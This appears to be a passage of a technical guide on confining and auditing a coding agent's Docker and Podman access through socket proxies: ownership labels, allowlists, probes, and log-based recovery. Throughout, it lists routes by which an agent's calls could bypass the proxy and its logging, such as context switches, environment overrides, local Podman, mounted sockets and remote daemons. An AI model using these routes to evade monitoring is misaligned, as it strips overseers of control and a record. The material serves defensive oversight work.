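The rule for `DELETE /containers/*` would let an agent delete anyone's containers if the proxy checked only the path. To prevent this, the proxy can label everything the agent creates and let the agent delete only objects with that label.

Buildkite's *Sockguard* (2017), an unrelated project with almost the same name as CodesWhat's, used this method for automated software builds. It labeled new containers, images, volumes and networks with `com.buildkite.sockguard.owner`, set to the proxy's identifier, and checked that label before forwarding later calls. Buildkite has discontinued the experiment and recommends other isolation tools, but CodesWhat's ownership setting works similarly.

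When the agent sends `DELETE /containers/tests`, the proxy inspects `tests`, finds the label `com.sockguard.owner=s42` and forwards the request. Under a strict rule, the proxy refuses the same request for the developer's `web` container, which has no such label. According to CodesWhat's documentation, the proxy denies access to objects with another owner's label, but the documentation is unclear about containers with no owner label. An administrator should test this case, because containers created before the proxy was installed don't have one.

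The daemon stores the labels, so they survive a restart of the proxy. Each session needs an identifier that is never reused, or a later agent would inherit an earlier agent's objects. The proxy also has to overwrite any owner label the agent puts in a create request.

Prune calls don't name an object, so there is nothing to inspect beforehand. The proxy can instead add a filter to the query:

```
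POST /volumes/prune?filters={"label":["com.sockguard.owner=s42"]}
```

The daemon then considers only the agent's volumes. CodesWhat's proxy adds such filters to prune calls, lists and event streams.

An agent can create a volume that lacks the ownership label. If it runs `docker run -v testdata:/data ...` and `testdata` doesn't exist, the daemon creates the volume as part of creating the container, so the proxy gets no separate request to label. A strict ownership rule will later stop the agent from deleting its own volume, which is annoying but safe. The proxy can avoid this by creating the volume itself, with the label, before it forwards the container request.

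The other gap is more dangerous because an agent that can't delete the volume `dbdata` may still be able to mount it in a new container and delete the files inside. The proxy therefore has to check the owner of every existing volume named in a create request and of every container named in `VolumesFrom`.

Exec instances are easy to overlook when writing ownership rules because they have their own IDs. Buildkite's list of endpoints includes an ownership check for creating an exec instance but not for starting one. The IDs are long and random, so another client is unlikely to guess one, but it could find them by inspecting a container. A complete check would look up which container the instance belongs to.

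With ownership rules in place, a mistaken agent can destroy only its own work, but that may include hours of test data. The proxy could save this data before it forwards the deletion.

### Proxies that alter requests and responses

Some proxies can make larger changes to a request than adding a label. mikesir87's *docker-socket-proxy* (2024) can rewrite mount paths, so that a container's `/workspaces/test-repo` becomes the matching directory on the host. The workspace would then not need the same path inside and outside the agent's container. The proxy can also replace one image with another and restrict which registries images may come from. It allows everything by default, so it needs explicit rules to protect anything.

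js-murph's proxy can replace, add or delete fields in a request, for instance to give every new container a particular mount. Additions such as labels or memory limits rarely confuse an agent. Silently removing something it asked for is riskier. If the proxy deletes a mount from the request, the container starts normally and the tests fail later because of missing files, and the agent may then try to repair working code. A refusal is usually clearer.

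A proxy can hide objects by altering responses. mikesir87's proxy can restrict lists of containers, images, networks and volumes to those with certain labels. This keeps an agent from mistaking a colleague's container for a leftover, but it isn't access control. An agent that knows or guesses a hidden container's name, such as `web`, can still inspect or delete the container if the other rules permit it.

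tanowaf's *Yet-Another-Docker-Socket-Proxy*, which was still unfinished in August 2026, aims to limit both which containers a client can list and which ones it can inspect or change. It answers refused requests with 404 instead of 403. That is a poor choice for creating containers, because Docker's client would respond by trying to download the image.

### Policy engines

When rules depend on several fields at once, it can be easier to write them in a language made for the purpose. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general program for evaluating such rules, which administrators write in a language called Rego. *Docker Socket Firewall* connects OPA to a socket proxy. For each request, it passes OPA a document like this one and forwards the request only if the result is `true`:

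```json
{
  "Method": "GET",
  "Path": "/v1.39/containers/json?",
  "Headers": {"User-Agent": "Docker-Client/18.09.1 (darwin)"},
  "Body": null
}
```

For a create request, `Body` would contain the settings, so a Rego rule could permit exactly one mount source or accept a device only with a particular image. The rules are in text files, so an administrator can review and test them like other code. This setup is probably more complex than necessary for one agent with a short list of permitted calls.

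A poorly written rule can miss requests even when a policy engine evaluates it. A sample policy in *Docker Socket Firewall* blocks Dockerfiles that contain the line `FROM node`. The rule compares the image name with the exact text `node`, so `FROM node:22` would pass. It also works only with the classic builder, because BuildKit doesn't send the Dockerfile in the build request.

The order and scope of rules cause similar mistakes. The example configuration for js-murph's proxy blocks requests to list volumes under `/v1.*/volumes` and ends with a rule that allows everything else. Docker also accepts paths without a version, so the last rule would allow a request for `/volumes` unless the proxy adds the version itself. If the last rule instead denies everything else, as in the policy for `s42`, a request that the earlier rules miss is blocked.

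### Enhanced Container Isolation

Docker Desktop offers Business subscribers a set of protections called Enhanced Container Isolation (ECI), which includes an API proxy that by default blocks containers from mounting the Docker socket. An administrator can allow exceptions by listing images, then restrict those containers with a list of commands. ECI can restrict an agent that runs in a container, but the two lists don't apply to an agent that uses Docker Desktop directly from the host's terminal.

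The image list specifies the images whose containers may mount the socket. Docker Desktop downloads the digests of the listed images from their registries and compares them with the image that the container uses, so an agent can't get access by naming its own image `docker:cli`. The `allowDerivedImages` setting also allows local images built on a listed image, which adds up to a second to each container start. This setting is risky if the agent can build images, because it could add any program to a permitted base.

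The command list either permits only the listed commands or blocks them and permits the rest. A block list might look like this:

```json
"commandList": {
  "type": "deny",
  "commands": ["push", "build"]
}
```

The error for a blocked `docker push` includes the API path, `/v1.43/images/myimage/push`, which suggests that ECI checks API requests and not just typed commands. If so, a program that uses the socket directly should be blocked too. Docker recommends block lists, but a list of permitted commands is safer for an agent because, as raesene pointed out, anyone who lists what is forbidden has to think of everything. Neither type of list can express a condition such as "create containers, but only with this mount".

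Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation limitations* describes several other constraints. All containers with socket access share one command list, so an administrator can't give a test agent and a deployment tool different rules. The list doesn't yet support some commands, including `compose` and `plugin`. An image that exists only on the local machine can't be given socket access unless it derives from a listed image or the administrator permits all images. If a listed image changes in its registry, ECI may block the local copy until someone downloads the new version.

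On Windows, Docker Desktop can use WSL 2, the built-in system for running Linux, as its backend. A user can then open a root shell in Docker Desktop's virtual machine and change its settings, and an agent with that user's rights could do the same. Docker recommends the Hyper-V backend instead for the strongest protection.

These controls have had two reported flaws. Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored its command restrictions, but the bug affected only containers with permission to use the socket, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-10657* (2025). From version 4.41.0 until the fix in 4.59.0, ECI checked only one of two equivalent mount fields, so a container could receive the socket without permission, according to Docker's record of CVE-2026-6406 (2026).

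### New fields and Podman's second API

Anyone who writes body rules could repeat the mount flaw, because the Engine API often has an older and a newer way to request the same thing. A rule that covers only one of them can pass every test its author thinks of. Docker also adds fields in new API versions. A proxy that blocks known dangerous fields lets each new field through until someone updates the proxy, while one that accepts only listed fields rejects it.

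An administrator can also restrict requests to a reviewed API version. With wollomatic's proxy, the pattern `/v1\.54/...` limits requests to version 1.54, and setting `DOCKER_API_VERSION=1.54` in the agent's environment makes Docker's client use that version. This gives some protection after a daemon upgrade, because the daemon often ignores newer fields in requests for older versions, though it isn't guaranteed to ignore all of them.

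Podman needs more care because its native API shares the socket with the Docker-compatible one. Native requests use paths such as `/v5.0.0/libpod/containers/create` and differently named settings, so a rule that checks `HostConfig.Privileged` would miss a native request for a privileged container. A loose pattern such as `.*/containers/create` matches both paths.

An agent that uses Docker's client doesn't need Podman's native API, so the proxy can refuse every path that contains `/libpod/`. For agents that do need it, LinuxServer.io added separate `LIBPOD_` variables in June 2026. Only those for the connection check and the version are on by default. `LIBPOD_PLAY` calls for particular caution because it lets a client create containers from a Kubernetes file, and a body rule written for ordinary create requests would not apply.

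### Deriving and testing the rules

It is hard to write an allowlist from memory, since even one `docker run` produces several requests. It is better to start from a log:

1. **Record normal work.** In an isolated environment without valuable data, let the proxy forward everything. The example configuration for session `s42` already does this, apart from its limit on bind mounts. Body rules also need a recorder that saves bodies.
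2. **Generalise the paths.** Replace container IDs and names with `[^/]+` or `*`, remove duplicates and sort the result by method.
3. **Review each entry.** The agent may have made a call that it didn't need, such as listing every image on the machine. A call belongs on the list only if the work requires it.
4. **Add the rare cases.** Record a run without the image on the machine, one with a failing test and one that somebody interrupts.
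5. **Refuse everything else**, and read the log of refusals during the first weeks.

A program such as Traefik makes the same few calls every day, but a coding agent may solve the same task differently each time, so one recorded session is not enough to base the rules on. Some of the refused requests in the log will be legitimate ones that did not appear in the recording.

Rules that are too strict can also cause damage. Watchtower's guide describes an update in which Watchtower stops and removes a web server's old container, but the proxy then refuses a call needed to create the new one, so the server stays down. To prevent this, at start-up Watchtower can test every call it needs, using targets that don't exist. If a required call fails the test, Watchtower stops before changing anything.

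The same trick works for testing refusals. If the agent asks to delete a container that doesn't exist, a 403 shows that the proxy refused the call. A 404 normally means that the request got past the rules and the daemon found nothing to delete. For a create request, the missing object can be the image:

```
curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' \
  -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -d '{"Image":"probe.invalid/none:1","HostConfig":{"Binds":["/etc:/probe"]}}' \
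  http://proxy:2375/v1.54/containers/create
```

The expected result is 403, because `/etc` is not a permitted source. If the mount check fails, the daemon returns 404 for the missing image and creates nothing. The test uses `curl` because Docker's own client would then try to download the image. Run from the agent's container, a short set of probes for the `s42` policy might look like this:

| Probe | Expected | A different result means |
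|---|---|---|
| Delete a container that doesn't exist | 404 | 403: the rule is too tight |
| Export a container that doesn't exist | 403 | 404: the agent can export data |
| Create with `/etc` in `Binds` | 403 | 404: the mount check failed |
| Create with `/etc` in `Mounts` | 403 | 404: the check covers only one field |
| Create with `Privileged` set to `true` | 403 | 404: the agent can start privileged containers |
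| Create with `PidMode` set to `host` | 403 | 404: the agent can join the host's process namespace |
| Request `/v5.0.0/libpod/info` | 403 | 200: Podman's native API is open |

All the create probes name the same missing image. Going by its documentation, CodesWhat's version 0.3 would probably fail the `PidMode` probe. Prune calls don't name a target, so a prune probe can instead filter for a label that no object has. Ownership rules have to be tested on a real object, so someone creates an empty, unlabelled container outside the proxy and checks that the agent can't delete it.

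The administrator should repeat the probes after every upgrade of the proxy, the daemon or the client. The `Mounts` probe checks for the same kind of error as CVE-2026-6406.

Upgrades can break permitted calls too, so the test should include a normal run. The release notes for Docker Desktop 4.68.0, from April 2026, list a fix for an ECI fault that made containers hang during creation. Client updates can also require new rules. Recent versions of Traefik send `HEAD /_ping` to find out the API version, and wollomatic had to tell users to permit it. Without that rule, Traefik assumes version 1.51 and stops working with older daemons.

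## Checking that no client goes around the proxy

The proxy logs and filters only the calls that reach it. If a client connects to the daemon some other way, often because someone changed a setting for an unrelated reason, its calls don't appear in the proxy's log. The Docker daemon passes each API call to any authorization plugins it has, whichever socket the call arrives on. But with a socket proxy, the administrator has to check each route to a daemon separately.

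### How the Docker client picks a daemon

Docker's command-line client uses the first of these settings that it finds:

1. The `--host` or `--context` option on the command line. Giving both is an error.
2. The environment variable `DOCKER_HOST`, if it isn't empty.
3. The environment variable `DOCKER_CONTEXT`, which holds the name of a context.
4. The current context saved in `~/.docker/config.json`.
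5. The built-in `default` context, which on Linux and macOS means `/var/run/docker.sock`.

This order comes from the documentation of the client's code on pkg.go.dev. Docker's command reference contradicts it on one point, giving `DOCKER_CONTEXT` priority over `DOCKER_HOST` in its table of variables. The code documentation is probably right, since it describes this case in detail and the documentation of Docker's Go library, also on pkg.go.dev, agrees with it. An administrator can avoid the conflict by setting `DOCKER_HOST` and leaving `DOCKER_CONTEXT` unset.

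The Python library aiodocker also puts `DOCKER_HOST` ahead of `DOCKER_CONTEXT`, but a program can override both by passing an address or a context name. Go programs often use the function `FromEnv`, which ignores `DOCKER_CONTEXT`, according to Rancher Sandbox's *Deep Review* (2026). The program act, which runs GitHub's automated workflows locally, ignores contexts when it searches for a socket. A copy of its code in devstar.cn's *docker socket* shows that it tries `DOCKER_HOST`, then a fixed list of paths, including those of Podman, rootless Docker, Docker Desktop and Colima (another way to run Docker on a Mac). It takes the first path that exists, without testing whether it can connect.

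`DOCKER_HOST` is therefore a better way than a context to direct an agent to the proxy. With a context, `docker` commands might appear in the log while a test script written in Go or Python bypassed the proxy by using the default socket.

### How a context switch empties the log

Suppose an agent runs under a developer's account and reaches the proxy only through a Docker context named `agent-proxy`. The developer runs `docker context use default` in another terminal to look at a container, and forgets to switch back. This command changes the saved configuration, which according to Docker affects every shell and session that shares the file. The agent's next `docker run` therefore goes to `/var/run/docker.sock`. It succeeds without an error, and the proxy's log gets no new entries.

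The developer could have run a single command with `docker --context default`, which doesn't change the saved setting. The command `docker context ls` lists each context with its address and marks the active one with an asterisk.

If `DOCKER_HOST` contains the proxy's address, switching contexts doesn't redirect the agent. The client warns that the variable overrides the active context, which puzzled a user in the Docker forum thread *Inconsistency in rootless mode configuration*. According to the same thread, rootless Docker suggested during installation that the user add `export DOCKER_HOST=unix:///run/user/1000/docker.sock` to `~/.bashrc`. If the agent's shell reads that file, this line replaces the proxy's address.

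The agent can change the variables and files that hold all of these settings. Making `config.json` read-only wouldn't help much, because the agent can point the client to a different configuration directory. The lasting remedy is to make the real socket inaccessible to the agent's account. Switching contexts then produces a "permission denied" error, which somebody will notice.

### Podman connections

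Podman uses an API service only in remote mode. Ubuntu's *plucky (1) docker.1.gz*, a copy of the Podman 5.4 manual, lists the default for `--remote` on Linux as false. The options `--connection` and `--url` and the environment variables `CONTAINER_CONNECTION` and `CONTAINER_HOST` turn remote mode on, and a setting in `containers.conf` can too.

In remote mode, Podman looks for the service's address in this order:

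1. The command line.
2. `CONTAINER_HOST`.
3. The destinations listed in `containers.conf`, except in the copy under `/usr/share/containers`.
4. Podman's default socket.

Podman stores connections that users add with `podman system connection add` in `podman-connections.json`, in the user's configuration directory. According to Podman (2020), the variable `PODMAN_CONNECTIONS_CONF` can point to a different file. An audit should therefore run `podman system connection list` in the agent's own environment. If the ReadWrite column says "true", the connection is in this JSON file and Podman's commands can edit it. Other connections come from `containers.conf`.

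Podman's equivalent of switching Docker contexts is `podman system connection default`, which changes the destination for later commands. On macOS and Windows, Podman normally runs containers in a Linux virtual machine and reaches it through a connection. Podman makes the first machine the default, and creating more machines doesn't change this.

If `CONTAINER_HOST` is missing from one of the agent's shells, the ordinary `podman` command on Linux falls back to local mode and creates the container itself instead of failing. The agent notices nothing unless it looks for a container it created earlier through the proxy.

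Podman 6 adds another way for a client to bypass the proxy. Earlier versions read every `containers.conf` in order, so a file in the user's home directory changed only the settings it contained. Podman 6 reads only the main file with the highest precedence, which is the one in the home directory if it exists (Podman, 2026). If the administrator turned on remote mode in `/etc/containers/containers.conf` and the agent's account has its own file with one unrelated setting, Podman ignores the administrator's file after the upgrade and works locally.

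The new version still loads extra files from "drop-in" directories, whichever main file it chose. Among these is one for each user ID, so an administrator can configure an agent with ID 1501 like this:

```toml
# /etc/containers/containers.rootless.conf.d/1501/50-proxy.conf
[engine]
remote = true
active_service = "proxy"

[engine.service_destinations.proxy]
uri = "unix:///run/agent-proxy/s42.sock"
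```

This still applies if the agent's home contains an unrelated file, but the agent can override it with its own drop-in file or a command-line option, so it only prevents accidental bypasses of the proxy.

### Podman without a socket

On Linux, a Podman command needs no running service. Packt's *Podman daemonless architecture* describes a single program that is both the command line and the container engine, and ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman* explains that it starts containers through its own child processes. A socket proxy in front of Podman's API service therefore receives calls only from clients in remote mode and from programs that use the Docker-compatible API. Nothing else that an agent does with `podman` appears in the proxy's log.

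The command's name isn't a reliable guide either, because the `podman-docker` package installs a command called `docker` that runs Podman. An agent that types `docker run` on such a machine may create a local Podman container. Setting `DOCKER_HOST` probably makes no difference, because the Podman 5.4 manual doesn't list it among its environment variables. According to Red Hat's *Using the container-tools API*, the package also makes `/var/run/docker.sock` a link to Podman's socket, so real Docker clients reach Podman too.

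For complete coverage, two things have to change:

1. **Replace the client.** The agent can have `podman-remote` instead of `podman`. As Debian's *remote_client.md* explains, `podman-remote` can only connect to a service, so a missing variable leads to an error or to another socket, but never to a local container. It uses Podman's native API, so the proxy has to permit and check `/libpod/` paths. An agent that doesn't need Podman's own features can use Docker's client instead, and the proxy can continue to refuse those paths. Buildah, which builds images without a service, has to go as well.
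2. **Prevent local containers.** The agent could download another copy of `podman` or build one. Rootless Podman normally needs a new user namespace, so the administrator should stop the agent from creating one.

The agent's container in the example setup for session `s42` already meets the second condition in most cases. Docker's default system-call filter stops a container without extra capabilities from creating user namespaces, and the agent can't change the filter from inside. If the agent runs directly on the host, moving it into a container is easier than turning off user namespaces with a kernel setting, which usually affects the whole machine and would break a rootless daemon there.

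The proxy doesn't record ordinary `podman` commands. An administrator who wants to keep allowing them can trace the agent's processes instead, since local Podman containers descend from the agent's own command. Podman also keeps an event log, but the agent can turn it off for its commands. To reconstruct a session that used both the proxy and ordinary `podman`, someone has to combine the proxy's log with the process trace.

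### Other routes to a daemon

| Route | Remedy | Could the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Client settings | Set `DOCKER_HOST` or a Podman connection to the proxy | Yes |
| Original socket, through group membership | File permissions and a separate account | Not without root |
| Sockets of rootless daemons and Docker Desktop | Separate account, or a container (its own mount namespace) without those sockets | Not without root |
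| Socket mounted into a container that the agent starts | Mount rule in the proxy | Not unless it can edit the proxy's configuration |
| Remote daemon over SSH or TCP | No SSH keys or certificates, and a firewall outside the agent's container | Not unless it finds other credentials and a permitted address |
| Remote builder | The same, plus removal of the saved builder | It could restore the builder's settings, but not the network access |
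| containerd's socket | Access for root only, and no mount into the agent's container | Not without root |
| Local Podman | Removal of the client, and no new user namespaces | It could reinstall the client, but not lift the block |

Removing a client is never enough by itself, because a general tool for web requests such as `curl` can also call the API. Red Hat's guide shows this for Podman, and Docker's API works the same way.

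**Sockets on the same machine.** An administrator can start by listing the sockets that exist:

```
sudo find /run /home -type s \( -name '*docker*' -o -name '*podman*' \
  -o -name '*containerd*' -o -name '*buildkit*' \)
```

Whether the agent's account can open each socket in the list depends on the owner, group and permissions of the socket and of every directory above it. If the path is a link, as with `podman-docker`, the target's permissions apply. A socket with an unusual name won't appear in the list, so the daemon's configuration is worth checking too.

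Because open sessions keep their old group membership, the administrator should also check the `Groups` line in `/proc/<process ID>/status` for a running agent. If that line lists the `docker` group's ID, the agent can probably still open the original socket.

An agent under a separate account normally can't reach other users' rootless sockets, but it might start its own rootless daemon, whose socket would have no proxy in front of it. Blocking user namespaces also prevents this.

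Many test tools and build images expect `/var/run/docker.sock` to be mounted into their container, so an agent may mount it while following ordinary instructions. A program in that container could then call the daemon directly, so the proxy's mount rules have to refuse such mounts. On the `s42` daemon, the dangerous path is `/run/user/1500/docker.sock`, since `agentd` owns that socket and normally can't open the host's. If the tests need Docker, the container can use the session's proxy socket instead, which logs its calls.

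A shared daemon may already have containers with the socket mounted, such as monitoring tools or an automatic updater. An agent allowed to run `docker exec` in one of them could reach the daemon through that socket. The administrator should inspect every existing container for socket mounts, and the proxy should permit `exec` only in the agent's own containers.

**Remote daemons.** If Docker's client uses an address such as `ssh://user@192.168.64.5`, it sends its requests to `/var/run/docker.sock` on the other machine, and the local proxy doesn't receive them. Saved contexts and Podman connections often contain such addresses, so the lists from the earlier checks are a good place to look for them. The coding agent's environment should contain no SSH key for an account that can use Docker. It should also have no access to the developer's SSH agent, which would allow logins with the developer's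 keys. VS Code's dev containers forward the SSH agent by default if it is running.

If the agent has to work on a remote machine, a proxy should run there, and the agent's account on that machine should be able to reach only that proxy.

Daemons can also listen on TCP, by convention on port 2375 without encryption and 2376 with encryption. The command `sudo ss -ltnp` lists listening TCP ports on the host. This check is especially important for the `s42` configuration, which lets the agent reach the host at `host.docker.internal`. The agent could reach a second daemon on the host's port 2375 unless a firewall blocked the connection.

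Buildx can send a build to a BuildKit server on another machine, in a Kubernetes cluster or in a commercial cloud service. `docker buildx ls` lists the builders an account has saved, and `docker buildx use` selects one for later `docker buildx build` commands, much like a context switch. If the builder pushes the result straight to a registry, the local log may not record the build at all. Similarly, `podman farm` distributes builds among several machines.

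Deleting saved builders prevents their accidental use, but the agent can add them again. For lasting protection, the agent's network should permit only the addresses it needs, and its environment should hold no credentials for a build service.

Clients such as `ctr` and `nerdctl` can create containers through the containerd socket, usually `/run/containerd/containerd.sock`, without involving `dockerd`. The proxy would not log these containers, and `docker ps` would not list them. By default only root can open this socket, so the audit mostly has to confirm that nobody loosened its permissions or mounted it for the agent. A rootless Docker daemon may start its own containerd, with another socket in the runtime directory of the user running the daemon.

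### Sending a marked request from every client

The most direct test is to send a harmless request that is easy to recognise and look for it in the log. A convenient choice is to ask for details of a container that doesn't exist and put the mark in its name. The request changes nothing, and even a log without bodies or headers includes the path. For a test on December 5, the commands might be:

```
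docker container inspect probe-docker-1205
docker compose -p probe-compose-1205 ps
podman container inspect probe-podman-1205
python3 -c 'import docker; docker.from_env().containers.get("probe-python-1205")'
```

Compose filters its container list by project label, so the label in the request's query string serves as its mark. A custom header works less well as a mark because clients other than Docker's own may not send it and many proxies don't log headers.

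The clients' output isn't enough to judge the result. In three of the four cases the client reports that the container doesn't exist, and it would report the same from the wrong daemon. Only the log differs, as in this illustrative result:

| Client | Entry in the proxy's log | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `docker` | `GET /v1.54/containers/probe-docker-1205/json`, 404 | The call went through the proxy |
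| `docker compose` | `GET /v1.54/containers/json?filters=...probe-compose-1205...`, 200 | The call went through the proxy |
| `podman` | None | The command ran in local mode |
| Python script | None | Its shell started without `DOCKER_HOST` |

An entry with status 403 would also be a pass, since the proxy can refuse only a call that it receives.

The test commands must run in the same environment as the agent's commands, because a developer's terminal may have variables that the agent's shell lacks, and the reverse is just as common. Ideally, the agent's framework sends the marked requests through the same tool that the agent uses, once at the start of each session, and stops if one is missing from the log. The list of clients should include editor extensions, test libraries and anything started by a scheduler. The test needs repeating after a client upgrade, because an update like Podman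 6 can change the result even if the agent's settings stay the same.

### Matching containers to create calls

The marked requests test only the clients that someone thought of. A second test compares the containers that the daemon created with the create calls in the log. If a container has no matching create call, the request that created it may have bypassed the proxy.

A list from `docker ps --all` at the end of the day would omit containers that the daemon had already removed, including every test run with `--rm`. The daemon's event stream is a better source. A collector outside the agent's reach has to save the events as they occur, for example with `docker events --format json`. The administrator can then extract the container IDs from both files for the same period:

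```
jq -r 'select(.Type == "container" and .Action == "create") | .Actor.ID' \
  events.json | sort -u > created.txt

jq -r 'select(.event == "response" and .status == 201) | .object_id' \
  proxy.log | sort -u > logged.txt

comm -23 created.txt logged.txt
```

The last command prints the IDs that are in the daemon's list but not in the proxy's. The proxy's list also includes IDs of other objects, such as networks and exec instances, but these don't affect the result because they never match a container's ID.

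Suppose the agent works on a developer's machine and finds the proxy through the context `agent-proxy`. In one day the daemon creates 40 containers, and 37 of their IDs are in the log:

```
matched = 37 / 40 = 92.5%
unmatched = 40 - 37 = 3
```

The percentage matters less than the three containers, because any one of them could have mounted the host's root directory. The administrator first saves the output of `docker inspect` for those that still exist, since someone might delete them during the investigation. For the others, the saved events give at least the name, image and labels. The next step is to compare each creation time with the proxy's log, the agent's transcript and the dates of the configuration files:

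| Container | Details | What happened at that time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3fa2` | Created at 10:12:44 with a random name | The log shows a `POST /build` from 10:12:31 to 10:13:20 | Part of a classic build |
| `b07e` | Created at 11:05:09, named `tests-17` | The log has a create request for that name, but no response; the proxy restarted a second later | Logged call with a missing ID |
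| `91cd` | Created at 14:31:52, with a Compose label for the agent's project | The log has no entries from 14:30 to 15:10; `config.json` changed at 14:30 | Call went around the proxy |

Docker's classic builder runs each `RUN` instruction in a temporary container. The daemon creates this container while it handles the build request, so there is no separate create call. The daemon also creates the containers of Swarm services without a separate create call, and their labels identify the service.

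The proxy logged the request before forwarding it, but stopped before it could log the response with the new container's ID. The agent then tried again and received a 409 error because the name `tests-17` was already in use. The log includes this error, which supports the explanation that the first request created the container. Even without the error, the matching name, image and time would be fairly good evidence.

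The developer switched Docker contexts at 14:30 and switched back at 15:10, so the agent's calls bypassed the proxy for 40 minutes. The agent's transcript shows an ordinary `docker compose up` at 14:31, so the agent wasn't trying to hide anything. The proxy's log is missing every call from that period, including any deletions. The daemon's saved events can fill part of the gap, because they include deletions and the commands that started exec sessions. Afterwards the administrator should move the agent to a separate account that can't open the original socket.

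On a shared daemon, the container may belong to a colleague, which is another reason to give an agent its own daemon. If no explanation fits, the safest assumption is that a client bypassed the proxy. The container's mounts and privileges then show how much the container could have changed.

The same comparison should cover events for deleted containers and for created and deleted volumes, networks and images, because a client that went around the proxy only to delete volumes would leave the result at 40 out of 40. Some of these events may have no matching log entry for innocent reasons, such as the automatic deletion of a container started with `--rm` or the daemon creating a volume as part of a container. Even a perfect match shows only that the calls went through the proxy, since the log doesn't cover what programs did inside their containers.

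Matching also covers only the daemon that supplied the events. The administrator has to repeat it for every daemon that the socket search found and check remote machines separately. With rootless Podman, each account has separate storage, by default under `~/.local/share/containers/storage`. If the API service runs as `agentd` and the agent runs `podman` locally under its own account, the service's list won't include the agent's containers. Running `podman ps --all` under each account lists the containers that still exist in the default location. Any container in the agent's own storage is a sign that the agent used Podman without the proxy.

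## Which changes can be reversed from the log alone

After an agent's mistake, an administrator may need to find out what happened, restore the configuration and restore the data. Suppose an agent has deleted the named volume `shop_dbdata`, which held a project's database. The log shows when the volume was deleted and which session sent the call. If the log also contains the request that created the volume, the administrator can create another with the same name, driver and labels. But the new volume will be empty, because the log never contained the database's files.

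A complete log usually shows what happened and is often enough to restore the configuration, but it is rarely enough to restore data. The main exception is data that the agent sent through the socket as an archive, for instance with `docker cp`, if the proxy stored the archive.

### Inverse calls

Some mutating calls have a direct inverse, which can normally be built from the original call's log entry alone. Reversing others also requires the prior state, because the request contains only a new value or the name of the deleted object. A few calls destroy data that no later call can restore, and some have effects outside the daemon.

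| Class | Call | Inverse | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inverse | Create a container, volume or network | `DELETE` on the new object | ID or name from the response |
| | Start a container | `POST /containers/{id}/stop` | Container ID |
| | Stop a container | `POST /containers/{id}/start` | Container ID |
| | Pause a container | `POST /containers/{id}/unpause` | Container ID |
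| | Rename a container | `POST /containers/{id}/rename` | Old name |
| | Add a new tag to an image | `DELETE /images/{name:tag}` | Tag from the query |
| | Connect a container to a network | `POST /networks/{id}/disconnect` | Network and container |
| Prior state needed | Change resource limits or the restart policy | `POST /containers/{id}/update` | Old limits and policy |
| | Remove a container | `POST /containers/create`, then `start` if it was running | All its settings |
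| | Overwrite a tag | `POST /images/{old ID}/tag` | ID of the image that had the tag |
| | Disconnect a container from a network | `POST /networks/{id}/connect` | Aliases and fixed addresses |
| | Remove a network | `POST /networks/create` | Driver, subnets, options and labels |
| | Remove an image | Pull by digest, then tag | Registry digest and tags |
| Data lost | Remove or prune volumes | None; `POST /volumes/create` makes an empty volume | A copy of the data |
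| | Prune containers | None for their files; `create` restores settings | Settings of each container |
| | Copy files over existing ones | None | The old files |
| Outside the daemon | Push an image | None in the Engine API | Previous digest in the registry |
| | Run a command with `exec` | None in the Engine API | What the command did |

Some logged calls changed nothing, so the administrator should check a call's status before reversing it. According to Docker, the daemon returns 304 when asked to start a container that is already running. Stopping the container to "undo" this request would shut down a program that somebody else had started. The status is not enough for volume creation, because the daemon reports success even if a volume with that name already exists, and returns the existing one. Deleting it to reverse the call would remove a volume that is older than the agent's request.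 The administrator can prevent this by comparing the creation time in the response with the time of the request.

A request to update a container's resource limits contains the new limits but not the old ones. Even if the log also contains the old limits, the administrator can't always copy them into a new request. For a container with no limit on its number of processes, an inspection may show `PidsLimit` as `null`. In an update request, `null` means "don't change", so removing a limit that the agent added requires the value `-1`. Similarly, since API version 1.55, an empty list clears the limits on reading from and writing to individual disks, while `null` or a missing field leaves them in place. Before that version, Docker accepted these fields but ignored them, so an older log may show a change that never took effect.

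If an agent tags a new build as `app:latest`, the daemon moves the tag from the old image without warning. Pulling a newer version of an image can move a tag in the same way. The old image normally stays on the machine without a tag until someone prunes it. The request doesn't include the old image's ID, so the proxy has to look up the tag and log the ID before forwarding the call.

**Networks.** To reconnect a container, the administrator needs its old aliases and any fixed addresses. Before API version 1.54, the daemon ignored a fixed MAC address (the hardware address of a network interface) in connect requests, so a container reconnected on an older daemon may get a different one.

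When `docker cp` overwrites a file, the archive in the request contains only the new version. If the old version came from the image and the container had never changed it, the image still has it. The administrator can recover it by creating a second container from the same image, without starting it, and copying the file out. This doesn't work for files in a volume or bind mount.

**Pruning.** To restore the settings of pruned containers, someone has to find the create request for each ID in the daemon's response.

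Pushing an image can overwrite a tag in a registry that other people use. If the request has no `tag` parameter, the daemon pushes every local tag of that image name, so one log entry may correspond to several overwritten tags. To reverse this, the administrator has to know which image each tag pointed to before, and the registry or somebody's machine must still have a copy of that image. Machines that have already downloaded the wrong image keep it.

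Stopping a container also doesn't undo what its program has already done, such as sending emails or changing a database.

### Rebuilding a container

The administrator can rebuild a container by resending its logged create request with any redacted values filled in. The request should identify the image by digest rather than tag, because the tag may now point to a different image. It should also use its original API version if the daemon still supports it. Since API version 1.52, for example, the daemon accepts a MAC address only for each network connection, not for the whole container.

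The create request describes the container on its first day. An agent or a colleague may later have renamed it, changed its limits or connected it to another network. The administrator has to apply those changes too, or start from a recent inspection instead. An inspection response isn't a valid create request, so someone has to rearrange it:

```
create request                        inspection response
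  top-level fields                <-  Config
  HostConfig                      <-  HostConfig
  NetworkingConfig
    EndpointsConfig               <-  NetworkSettings.Networks
                                      (aliases and fixed addresses only)
```

Since API version 1.44, a create request can include several networks, so separate connect calls are often unnecessary.

The rebuilt container still differs from the original in several ways:

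- **Writable layer.** It starts with the files from the image. If the agent had installed a compiler in the old container with `docker exec`, the compiler is gone. The log may contain the installation command, but running it again may install a newer version.
- **ID.** The daemon generates a new ID, and the create request has no field for choosing one. Anything that refers to the old ID stops working, including another container that shares this one's network through `container:<ID>`.
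- **Memory.** The program starts from the beginning. Open connections, unsaved work and anything held only in memory are lost. Pausing a container, by contrast, freezes its processes and keeps their memory.
- **Anonymous volumes.** The new container gets new, empty ones. If the deletion didn't include `v=1`, the old volumes still exist, and an earlier inspection contains their names. The administrator can mount them by name in the new create request.

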